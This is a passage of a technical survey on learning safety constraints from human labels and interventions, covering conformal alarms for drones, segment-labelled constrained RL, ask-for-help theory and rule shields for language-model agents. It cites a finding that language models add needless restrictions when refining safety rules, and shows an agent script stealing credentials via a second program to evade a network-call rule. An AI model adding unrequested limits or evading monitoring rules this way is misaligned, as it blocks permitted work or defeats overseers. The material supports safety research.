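The size of the region is set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to choose a cutoff with a known error rate. Suppose 19 numbers have come from an unknown source and a twentieth is about to arrive. If every order of arrival is equally likely, the twentieth is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the first 19 is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%, whatever the source's distribution.

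In general, if there are N earlier numbers and the new one may exceed the cutoff with a probability of at most ε, the cutoff is the k-th smallest number, with

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If k is greater than N, there is no such number, so ε must be at least 1/(N + 1). With 19 examples, the lowest possible error rate is 5%.

### A region around the stopped states

Feldman and colleagues apply this to distances between states.

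1. For each stopped state, the program finds the distance to the nearest other stopped state.
2. It sorts these distances and takes the k-th smallest as the cutoff r.
3. During a new run, it raises an alarm whenever the current state is within r of any stopped state.

Suppose a person has stopped 19 drone flights and only the drone's position matters. The distances from each stopping point to the nearest other one, in centimetres, are 4, 4, 6, 6, 9, 9, 11, 12, 12, 15, 18, 18, 20, 24, 26, 30, 35, 50 and 120. The suspected unsafe region consists of a ball of radius r around each stopping point.

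| Permitted miss rate ε | k | Cutoff r | Volume of each ball, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 30 cm | 1 |
| 10% | 18 | 50 cm | 4.6 |
| 5% | 19 | 120 cm | 64 |

At a miss rate of 5%, the cutoff depends entirely on the most isolated stopping point, and a drone sets off the alarm even when it is a metre from the nearest place where the person intervened.

A twentieth stopping point might lie close to some of the other 19 and shorten their distances. The program calculates the cutoff without it, so the cutoff may be too large but never too small. If no two pairs of points are equally far apart, the expected share of future stopping points inside the region is between k/(N + 1) and (k + 1)/(N + 1), or 90 to 95% in the second row. Many conformal methods need separate examples to set the cutoff, but this one uses every stopped state both to define the region and to set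 its size, which helps when there are only a few.

The guarantee extends from single states to whole runs. An unsafe run triggers no alarm only if all its states are outside the region. That includes the state where the person would have stopped it, which is outside the region in at most a share ε of unsafe runs. If a share β of all runs is unsafe, then at most a share εβ of all runs becomes unsafe without an alarm. An operator whose drone fails in 52% of flights, and who tolerates failures without an alarm in 5% of flights, can therefore choose ε = 0.05 / 0.52 ≈ 0.096.

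### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false negatives but not false alarms. It holds for any measure of distance, even a useless one. For example, a program that compared states only by battery charge would meet it by raising the alarm on nearly every flight. In the break-even calculation, the guarantee sets a minimum for q, the share of mistakes that a rule covers, but does not limit f, the number of safe actions it blocks. Lowering the miss rate from 10% to 5% in that example would save another 0.05 per episode, but one extra false alarm every 40 episodes would cancel the saving.

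To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also use states from the safe runs. They subtract the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest stopped state, and calibrate the cutoff on this difference as before. A state 40 cm from a stopping point is then rated much safer if a safe flight passed 10 cm away than if the nearest one was two metres away. The miss rate stays within its limit, and the unsafe region includes less safe space.

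The alarm may also come too late, because the guarantee holds even if the alarm sounds only when the person would have stopped the run. The person therefore has to stop runs early enough to leave time for a response, or the program has to store a state from several steps before the failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) avoids part of this problem by calibrating on planned actions that led to a robot spilling a bottle. A backup controller can then take over before the robot carries out such a plan.

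The stated miss rate is an average over all the sets of stopped states that the person might have collected, so a particular set can have a higher miss rate. For conformal methods with separate calibration data, the exact spread is known. With 19 calibration states and a target of 90%, about one set in 12 covers less than 80% of future failures.

The program also copies the judgement of whoever stopped the runs, so a danger that person overlooks doesn't count as a miss. If two people label runs, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a region from each person's labels and checking how well it covers the other's stopping points. If the two people disagree, the operator can combine the regions, which satisfies both people but causes more false alarms.

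Finally, later failures have to resemble the earlier ones. If 10% of failures after deployment are of a kind missing from the 25 stopped states, a bound in the paper allows the miss rate to rise from 5% to as much as 23%. In a simulated test where the stopped flights all came from one half of a room, misses increased sharply as more flights started in the other half. When at least a quarter of the data came from that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5%. The person's examples thus have to include each kind of failure, but the proportions don't have to be exact.

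*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that keeps adjusting to its own prediction errors during deployment. The filter limits the share of errors over a long period, but a serious error can still occur at any step.

### Warnings for a quadcopter

Feldman and colleagues tested the alarm on a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. In one simulation, the drone's controller had no information about four obstacles, and 52% of flights crashed. The simulator itself stopped each flight on collision. They built the alarm from 25 crashes, tested it on 500 flights, and repeated this 20 times with new data. The share of flights that crashed without triggering the alarm stayed within εβ.

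The paper reports false alarms only as curves, but the differences are clear. At the same miss rate, the version that used both stopped and safe states had fewer false alarms than versions that used only one kind. It also outperformed two standard classifiers, a neural network and a support vector machine, and did about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. An alarm triggered only by unfamiliar states did poorly, because many safe flights began far from any recorded one.

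In another simulation, a neural network used camera images to steer the drone through a gate. One researcher watched videos of 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed about to miss the gate. If each video took ten seconds, this was about half an hour's work. The team used 30 of the stopped flights and 100 of the others to build the alarm, and the rest to test it.

Two images can differ in thousands of pixels and still show almost the same scene, so the program first compressed each image to 400 numbers. The team compared four ways to do this, and the average miss rate stayed below ε with all of them. Two versions of principal component analysis, a simple statistical technique, led to fewer false alarms than CLIP or a neural network trained on the small set of flights.

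A few stopped states are enough to learn the unsafe region, but the person may have to watch many flights to find them. Collecting 25 failures takes about 48 flights if 52% of flights fail, and about 2,500 if 1% fail. Labelling every action has the same drawback, although with stopped flights the person makes only one judgement per flight.

### Steering away from the region

The drone also needs a way to respond to an alarm, so Feldman and colleagues added a backup mode to a controller that plans the drone's flight several steps ahead. If the plan enters the suspected region, the drone steers towards the nearest recorded safe flight that stayed clear of the region, and later returns to its original controller.

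With 25 recorded crashes and ε = 0.1, this reduced collisions from 52% to 14% in 50 simulated flights. If every alarm had prevented a crash, the expected rate would have been about 5%. A larger test, with 500 flights at each of ten values of ε, came close to this prediction.

With the more obvious approach of never letting the original controller enter the region, 32% of flights ended in a collision. Penalising entry instead of forbidding it reduced this to 30%. Both methods changed the drone's routes, and it began to hit the corners of obstacles, where there were few recorded crashes. The region was calibrated for the old controller's mistakes and doesn't cover those a controller makes while staying outside it. Switching to a recorded safe route only after an alarm avoids this problem until the alarm sounds. A program trained on the same data to predict and minimise risk did hardly any better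 than the original controller, with collisions in 50% of flights.

For a test on a real drone, a researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for instance because the drone flew through a ladder or too close to a table. The improved controller then made 30 real flights, five on each of six routes. It generally stayed outside the unsafe region and flew higher over the table. It sometimes crossed the cutoff, perhaps because the real drone did not move exactly as simulated. The original controller flew these routes only in simulation, so the test does not measure how many real accidents the labels prevented.

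Such a safeguard can also slow a robot down. In *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026), a robot arm had to move a bottle past an obstacle, and a safeguard learned from yes-or-no answers supplied by the simulator. With the safeguard, the share of safe steps rose from 78% to 100%, but successful attempts fell from 13 to 11 out of 30, and the time to compute each batch of actions rose from 0.07 to 1.3 seconds.

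### One judgement for a whole run

Feldman and colleagues improved a finished controller with one batch of labels. An agent that is still learning keeps reaching new situations, so it needs new labels throughout training. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) reduce the labelling by asking for one judgement per stretch of behaviour, and only when the run is unfamiliar.

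The evaluator watches a run and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. A segment can be a single step or the whole run. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that operate a computer, with an automatic detector as the evaluator.

The program then has to work out which steps were to blame. It could estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these to get the probability for the segment. But in long segments the product is close to zero even if every step is probably safe: 1,000 steps that are each 99% safe give 0.00004. This makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment. If a state-action pair appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its safety is

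p_safe = g / (g + b),

and the program treats the pair as unsafe if this is below one half.

A truly unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero. With correct labels and enough data, the method has no false negatives. It still produces false positives, because a harmless action may often come before a failure. A harmless action that appears in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones gets an estimate of 0.4, and the method marks it as unsafe. Shorter segments reduce these errors but require more judgements, and only single-step segments are certain to remove them.

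False positives can also persist, because an agent that avoids an area wrongly marked as unsafe never produces the runs that would correct the error. The evaluator can object to the opposite mistake, since the agent enters areas marked as safe. Chirra and colleagues think persistent false positives are why their agents became too cautious when the program kept only recent labels.

The program gives similar states the same code and shows a run only if enough of its states have codes that no labelled run contained. As the agent settles into familiar behaviour, the program asks fewer questions without needing a fixed schedule. In one comparison, about 1,950 runs chosen this way led to better results than 2,000 chosen at random or by the program's uncertainty.

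The table compares agents that learned from these labels with agents that knew the true cost function, which assigns a cost to every unsafe step. Circle, Goal and Push are navigation tasks for a simple robot. Blocked Swimmer has a position limit, while Hopper and Walker2d are simulated legged robots with a speed limit.

| Task | Runs shown | Judgements | Return, learned cost | Return, known cost | Unsafe events, learned cost | Unsafe events, known cost |
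|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps | 0.4% of steps |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 647 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% of steps | 3.9% of steps |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,925 | 1,409 | 1,705 | 0.29% of steps | 0.19% of steps |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% of steps | 0.16% of steps |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35 per run (limit 40) | 34 per run |
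| Point Push | 6,409 | 6.4 million | 2.7 | 6.0 | 31 per run (limit 35) | 26 per run |

Chirra and colleagues report that, in 7 of 11 tasks, the learned cost function led to about 80% or more of the return achieved with the known cost function. The comparison favours the known function because its figures come from the best run, while those for the learned function are averages over six runs.

The saving in labels depends on the task. Judging 890 whole runs at ten seconds each would take about two and a half hours. But in Goal and Push, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so the evaluator had to judge every step. The labels for Point Goal would take 73 days without a break at the 0.8 seconds per label that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong. Three simulated driving tasks also needed a judgement for every step, because a beginner drives so badly that nearly every long segment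 would be unsafe. A script gave all the labels in these experiments, so no person spent this time.

A cost function learned with one robot can also be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues reused the cost functions from Point Circle and Point Goal to train a four-legged robot without new labels. The robot achieved 74% and 83%, respectively, of its return with the true cost function, and had fewer unsafe events in both tasks.

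### More from each label

Chirra and colleagues assume that the agent knows how much total cost is acceptable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) drop this assumption in *TraCeS*. After each step, their program estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable, and it attributes unsafe behavior to the steps where this probability drops. The agent then learns to keep at least 90% of its runs acceptable. In Walker2d, TraCeS used labels for about 5,700 runs, while the method of Chirra and colleagues used 15,200. In one version of Point Circle, however, TraCeS used more labels than their method, about 5,800 compared with 3,200.

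With only 1,000 labelled runs, the new method kept the average cost within the hidden limit in all 12 tasks, though often with a lower return. These runs had a label every 20 steps, or 50 per 1,000 steps. A person would not have to give each label separately, because Low and colleagues assume that a run cannot become acceptable again after a violation. If the person stops the run at the violation, all earlier labels are "acceptable" and all later ones are "unacceptable". With a single label at the end of each run, average costs exceeded the limit in two of four tasks, even with 5,000 runs.

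*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses stopped runs to train an agent that can learn only from existing recordings. At each step, a program predicts from the run so far whether it will end in a stop, and the step's penalty is the change in that prediction. If a lane change raises the prediction from 0.1 to 0.7, its penalty is 0.6. In simulated driving and a robot-arm task, this method reduced violations about fivefold. It also handled stops that came up to 15 steps too early or too late better than the two rival methods. However, the program finds steps that tend to precede a stop, which may not have caused it.

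People can also compare two runs and say which is safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that comparisons show the order of the runs but not how bad the worst ones are. Suppose nine runs have a harm score of 10 each and one has a score of 200, so the average is 29. A model that ranks them correctly but scores the worst at 40 would estimate an average of 13, and a dangerous policy would pass a limit of 25. Li and colleagues therefore add safe-or-unsafe labels and train the model to place unsafe runs well above the limit. They also train it on existing labels first, so that people have less to label while the agent learns.

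Learning from such judgements with a mathematical guarantee still requires a very large number of them. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the main term in the bound on human queries grows with the inverse eighth power of the permitted error, so halving that error multiplies the term by 256.

Most of these experiments used automatic labels, but real labels contain errors. When Low and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the average cost in Hopper rose from 18 to 34, above the limit of 25, although costs in three other tasks stayed within the limit. In a small test with a human annotator, the annotator judged whether a simulated two-legged runner fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs, their agent stayed upright in 67% of test runs, compared with 50% for the method of Chirra and colleagues, but the results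 varied widely over the three repetitions.

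## How many questions an agent must ask to avoid catastrophe

An agent that learns from labelled failures needs some runs to go wrong first. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a surgical robot's fatal error can't be undone. Where a single error could be irreparable, the agent has to ask before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out how often it must ask in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

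### The mentor model

The agent runs for T steps. At each step it receives an input x, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. It then either picks an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of action y, written μ(x, y), is the probability that the action causes no catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The product of all T payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, which the agent tries to maximize.

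An agent's chance of surviving is the product of its chances of surviving each step, so small risks add up. If it takes a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps, it has a 37% chance of surviving. To have a 99% chance, it must keep its average risk near one in 100 million per step.

The agent never sees the payoffs. It could observe that a catastrophe had happened, but not how likely it had been, and by then it would be too late to learn. Therefore, all its information comes from the mentor's answers.

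Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's:

R = Π μ(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ(x_t, agent's action).

If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. Most theory of this kind requires only that the average regret per step approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 errors in a million steps can meet that weaker standard, even though any one of them might be fatal.

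The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new inputs. The model assumes local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. Formally, if the agent faces x and copies the mentor's action for x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, using advice about the first spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk for the second. The assumption can fail if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm and the input records only the size.

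### Why occasional questions can fail

Local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks a question goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to, even if the agent knows L and every input in advance.

The proof constructs such a case. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, an interval divided into f equal sections, and the agent has two actions. In each section one action is perfectly safe and the other is dangerous, and which one is dangerous varies independently from section to section. The risk of the dangerous action is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, as steeply as local generalization permits. Since both actions are safe at the edges, an answer about one section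 doesn't help the agent in the next, so it has to ask in every section or guess.

Suppose T is a million, L is 1, there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and about 900,000 inputs fall into them. The agent guesses wrong for about half of these inputs, at an average risk of 0.000025 each. The risks add up to 450,000 × 0.000025 = 11.25, so the agent survives with a probability of about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

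An agent that asked 10,000 well-placed questions could learn the right action in all of these sections, but it too would fail in a case with more sections. The number of sections can't be too large, however, because adding sections also makes each error less dangerous. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong at every step would survive with at least 61% probability. The number of sections therefore has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. Such a number always exists if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero.

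The construction needs a mentor whose choices can change independently in any number of places. Real expertise usually has more structure. If a driver brakes whenever the gap to the next car is below some threshold, the agent only has to find that threshold. The VC dimension measures this kind of complexity as the largest number of inputs for which a class of policies contains every possible combination of actions. It is 1 for braking thresholds, because no threshold makes a driver brake at 30 metres but not at 20. For the sections it has no limit.

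### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in small regions. The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a test for unfamiliar inputs.

1. The agent has a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and each policy has a weight. It draws one at random according to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
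2. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. At the other steps, it looks for the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit the number of errors, and the distance test limits the harm of each. A parameter ε controls both. The agent makes roughly Tε errors, and each adds at most Lε^(1/n) to the risk. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but requires more questions. With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), and without constants and logarithms, the bounds are

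questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2));

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)).

For a million steps and one dimension, ε is 0.0001. The agent asks at random on one step in ten, or 100,000 times, and asks up to about 10,000 more questions about unfamiliar inputs. It makes about 100 errors, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the regret is at most about 0.01.

| Dimensions n | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Regret |
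|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 44 | 925,000 | 0.86 |

The last row corresponds to the highway simulator of Shperberg and colleagues, where an observation contains at least 44 numbers. In every row, the regret is the square of the share of steps on which the agent asks a question. In ten dimensions, the run would have to last 10^42 steps to bring that share down to 10% and the regret to 0.01.

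### What the bounds mean in practice

These are worst-case upper bounds, so an agent in ten dimensions may not need 720,000 questions, and a different algorithm might need far fewer.

The constants, however, make the guarantee weaker than the table suggests. The full bound on regret also contains L, the VC dimension and the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps. The logarithm alone raises the bound in one dimension from 0.01 to 0.14. In ten dimensions it raises the bound above 7, which is meaningless because regret cannot exceed 1. Part of the bound on questions grows with the nth power of the spread of the inputs. In ten dimensions, doubling the spread makes that part 1,024 times larger, and the bound then exceeds the number of steps.

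The algorithm is also hard to run. Its list may need up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension. With d = 3 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 7 × 10^16 policies. The agent must also measure exactly how similar two inputs are, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an unsolved problem. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it applies the wrong advice without asking.

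Saunders and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds per answer in Pong. At that rate, 100,000 answers would take 22 hours and 720,000 would take 160 hours. The mentor would also have to be available for the whole run, because nobody knows in advance when an unfamiliar input will appear. Unlike a good written rule, which covers a whole class of mistakes, each answer covers only a small neighbourhood of inputs.

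The design may still be useful where the numbers are not, because its random questions can reveal errors in situations that look familiar. An agent that asks only about unfamiliar inputs will not discover these errors. For experiments on when to hand over control, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of test environments with simulated experts. Its agents have no contact with an expert during training and must then decide when to ask in changed surroundings, whereas the agent in the theory can learn from its mentor throughout.

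### Irreversible actions

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. It therefore does not account for mistakes that make every later situation worse, such as a robot driving into a ditch. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent in an environment with irreversible actions and no restarts could earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

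*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only guess, but a single answer from a mentor tells it which action is better. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting point. An agent that takes the wrong action at the first step loses reward at every later step.

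The algorithm is almost the same as before. When the agent copies an answer from a similar state, its chances of reaching each possible next state differ only slightly from the mentor's. Over the whole run, these differences add up to about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Even if each one led to the worst possible future, it would cost at most T in reward, since the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. The total loss is therefore at most about

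T × T^(−1/(2n+2)) = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

and the number of questions grows at the same rate. For a million steps in one dimension, this means about 32,000 questions and an average loss of 0.03 per step. In ten dimensions it means 534,000 questions and a loss of 0.53.

The paper also gives new bounds for the original problem of avoiding catastrophe. In one dimension, the agent asks 32,000 questions instead of 100,000, but its regret is 0.03 instead of 0.01. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They expect existing recordings could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space of situations one answer at a time.

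### Mentors who make mistakes

All these bounds are relative to the mentor. If the mentor takes a one-in-a-million risk at each step, it has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent with a regret of 0.01 has a 36% chance. If the mentor has only a 1% chance of surviving, low regret is trivial, because no agent can have a regret above 0.01. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by comparing the logarithms of the two probabilities, so regret depends on their ratio. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to abandon the application.

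Their mentor also always gives the same answer to the same input, but people make random slips. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert whose answers are partly random. It describes the expert's confidence by a margin, the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the next most likely. With two possible actions, an expert who is right 75% of the time has a margin of 0.5, and one who is right 55% of the time has a margin of 0.1. The main term in the paper's bound on the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the less reliable expert may have to answer 25 times as many questions.

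The expert's random slips average out over many answers, so the agent learns what the expert would usually do. If the expert's usual answer is wrong, more questions do not help. In this theory, the agent can also recover from its own errors because a new episode always begins. When the agent can only study recordings of such an unreliable expert, the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

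An advisor can be unskilled as long as they are safe. In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the advisor must never enter a trap, a state that permanently reduces the achievable reward, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent can then do better than the advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and discards those that become too improbable. It takes an action only if the advisor would sometimes take it under every remaining hypothesis, which means the action is safe. Otherwise it hands control to the advisor. If the agent plans h steps ahead, the number of handovers grows as h^(1/4), and the share of reward it loses falls as h^(−1/4). For a million steps, that is about 32 handovers and a loss of 3%, ignoring constant factors. With only ten hypotheses, one of those factors raises the bound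 on the loss to 100%.

The reasoning fails if the advisor has even one unsafe habit, because the agent would conclude that the habitual action was safe. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), which can have several mentors, has the same weakness. This agent considers a huge loss possible, although the true rewards are never negative. Once it is used to high rewards, it believes it has little to gain from an untested plan and a lot to lose. When its forecast of future rewards drops below a threshold, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes a simply describable kind of event before a mentor has done so. Once a mentor has caused some kind of harm, the guarantee no longer rules out that the agent will repeat it.

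Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The share of time they are in control approaches zero, but slowly. With the schedule in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, after a million steps a mentor still takes over about once in every 100 of the agent's own steps and stays in control for 230 steps, so mentors are in charge about 70% of the time. The theory also describes an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly.

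Some agents have no mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets such an agent abstain for a reward of zero. If it acts, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. The paper's algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting in regions where acting has proved harmful. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent cannot safely find out whether acting would be beneficial. Abstaining removes the need to ask questions, but the agent gives up the reward it could have earned with advice.

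### Safe exploration from human feedback

A person can also label actions as safe or unsafe between episodes, so that the agent does not need an answer in the middle of a task. In Bennett, Misra and Kallus's *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022), the agent takes only actions that are safe under every possible safety rule that fits the labels so far. Between episodes, it asks for labels in states where these rules disagree, because each label there eliminates some of them.

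The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.5% requires about 15% more labels, but at least twice as many episodes. In a small test with 7,000 episodes, the agent took no unsafe actions and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. However, the method must start with a policy known to be safe, such as standing still, and the true safety rule must be among the candidates. The labels must also be free of errors, because one wrong label eliminates the true rule and the guarantee no longer holds.

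Noisy judgements are far more expensive. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* bounds the number of human queries by about

ε^(−8) + d^5 ε^(−7),

where d is now the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. The number of runs is about ε^(−6) + d^3 ε^(−5). If the agent could observe rewards and safety directly, about ε^(−6) runs would be enough. The step from runs to queries comes from noise, since many evaluators have to judge each run.

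The term with the eighth power is the larger one only when ε is smaller than 1/d^5. For a policy with eight parameters, that means an error below about 0.00003. At a more realistic error of 0.1, the eighth-power term is 100 million and the other is about 330 billion. These figures again omit constants and logarithms.

The method uses the judgements to estimate how far the current policy is from each safety limit, and subtracts an allowance for error. It then chooses an update small enough that none of these distances shrinks by more than half. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy is safe too, including those the program tries only to collect feedback. "Safe" here means within the limits on average over many runs, so a single response can still be harmful.

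In a test on a language model with eight adjustable parameters, none of the policies broke the safety limit, while 43.5% of a rival method's policies did. The model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, while the rival's reached 2.94. The feedback came from simulated evaluators, who gave 256 answers to each question, or about 157 million judgements over 300 updates. One person making a judgement every ten seconds would need 50 years without a break to give that many.

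## Safety rules of language-model agents revised from labelled errors

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, delete files or transfer money as well as write text. Users approve or refuse some of an agent's actions and complain about others. Each of these reactions labels an action as safe or unsafe, without a separate labelling job. Several groups have built programs that use such labels to correct written safety rules, but so far the labels in their tests have come from researchers, benchmarks or other language models.

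### Trigger, condition and response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing safety rules. Each rule has three parts. The trigger is the event that makes the system check the rule, usually an action the agent is about to take. The condition is one or more yes-or-no tests that must all be true for the rule to apply. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prescribed action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

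| Part | Money transfer | Household robot | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to transfer money | The robot is about to pour a liquid | The car's situation changes |
| Condition | The recipient is not a verified family member | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet | The vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres |
| Response | Ask the user to confirm | Stop | Set new distances for following, yielding and overtaking |

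The first rule lets a user send $100 to their son Bob without interruption but requires confirmation if the recipient is another Bob. A shield, software that sits between the language model and its tools, enforces the rules. Checking the conditions takes one to three milliseconds, while an average run lasts 10 to 25 seconds.

A false positive does more harm when a rule stops the agent than when it asks the user, because stopping ends the whole task and a question takes only a few seconds. Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions from 25 categories, and the agent tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 of them, about one in six, as harmless. Of the 89 programs that were not flagged, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not reproduced the fault it was asked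 for. The other 31 may be false negatives, and 22 of those belong to a single category, programs that leak information through side effects such as timing.

In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 59% to 54%. Twelve rules covered 250 risky scenarios, and the rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them. The researchers wrote the rules themselves from descriptions of the risks, so the tests measure how well rules work against dangers that the rule writers know about. The researchers do not report how long the rules took to write.

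### Broadening and narrowing a rule

Rules written in advance can become outdated when the agent gets a new model or new tools. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that revises an expert's rules using recorded runs. A person labels each run as safe or unsafe, but doesn't have to identify the action that made it unsafe. The rules flag a run if any of them applies to any of its actions. The program must broaden the rules if they miss an unsafe run and narrow them if they flag a safe one.

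The program repeats four steps.

1. It applies the current rules to all the labelled runs and collects the errors.
2. A logic-learning program looks for the smallest combination of conditions that is true of every missed unsafe run and of no wrongly flagged safe run.
3. The program turns these conditions into possible edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a separate case to which the rule also applies.
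4. It tests each edited version on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

People supply 16 to 24 conditions in advance for each type of agent. With 24 conditions there are about 17 million combinations, so the program cannot try them all and relies on the logic learner to pick out the promising ones. The program also cannot describe a danger for which no condition exists. People can use the errors that remain after the last revision to find where they need to write a new condition.

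Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with a rule against sending data out of a computer and a set of 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs. The original rule flags every

*network call*.

It catches nine of the ten unsafe runs, but it also flags nine harmless scripts that belong to package managers, the programs that download and install software. The logic learner finds that the condition "package manager" separates these scripts from the unsafe runs, and the first revision makes it an exception:

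*network call* and not *package manager*.

Precision, the share of flagged runs that really are unsafe, rises to 0.75, which means three false alarms for every nine correct ones. Recall, the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag, is still 0.9. The missed run stole login credentials through a script that started a second program to reach the network, so the condition "network call" was never true. The second revision keeps the existing rule and adds a separate case:

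(*network call* and not *package manager*) or (*reads credentials* and *contacts an external host*).

The rule now catches all ten unsafe runs. If the new case causes no further false alarms, precision rises slightly, to 10/13 or 0.77.

Both revisions could still fail outside these 25 runs. The exception would let a package manager install malicious software, and step 4 would reveal this only if one of the unsafe runs had included such an installation. The second revision may miss a theft that takes two steps, because Ma and colleagues require both new conditions to be true of the same action. In their example, the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the outside host at another. Catching such a theft requires a condition that tracks earlier actions, which the system allows.

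Ripple-down rules also grow by exceptions, but they require the expert to name the feature that distinguishes the new case from the old one. Here the expert supplies only a label, and the program finds the feature. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a compromise in which an expert explains the correction in plain language, a language model turns it into a rule, and a fixed program tests the rule on other cases. If the rule misses the case it was meant for, the language model broadens it. If it catches unrelated cases, the model adds conditions such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts. The expert approves the result. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that language models tend to add needless restrictions when they refine safety rules, which makes this kind of test useful.

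### Results from 291 labelled runs

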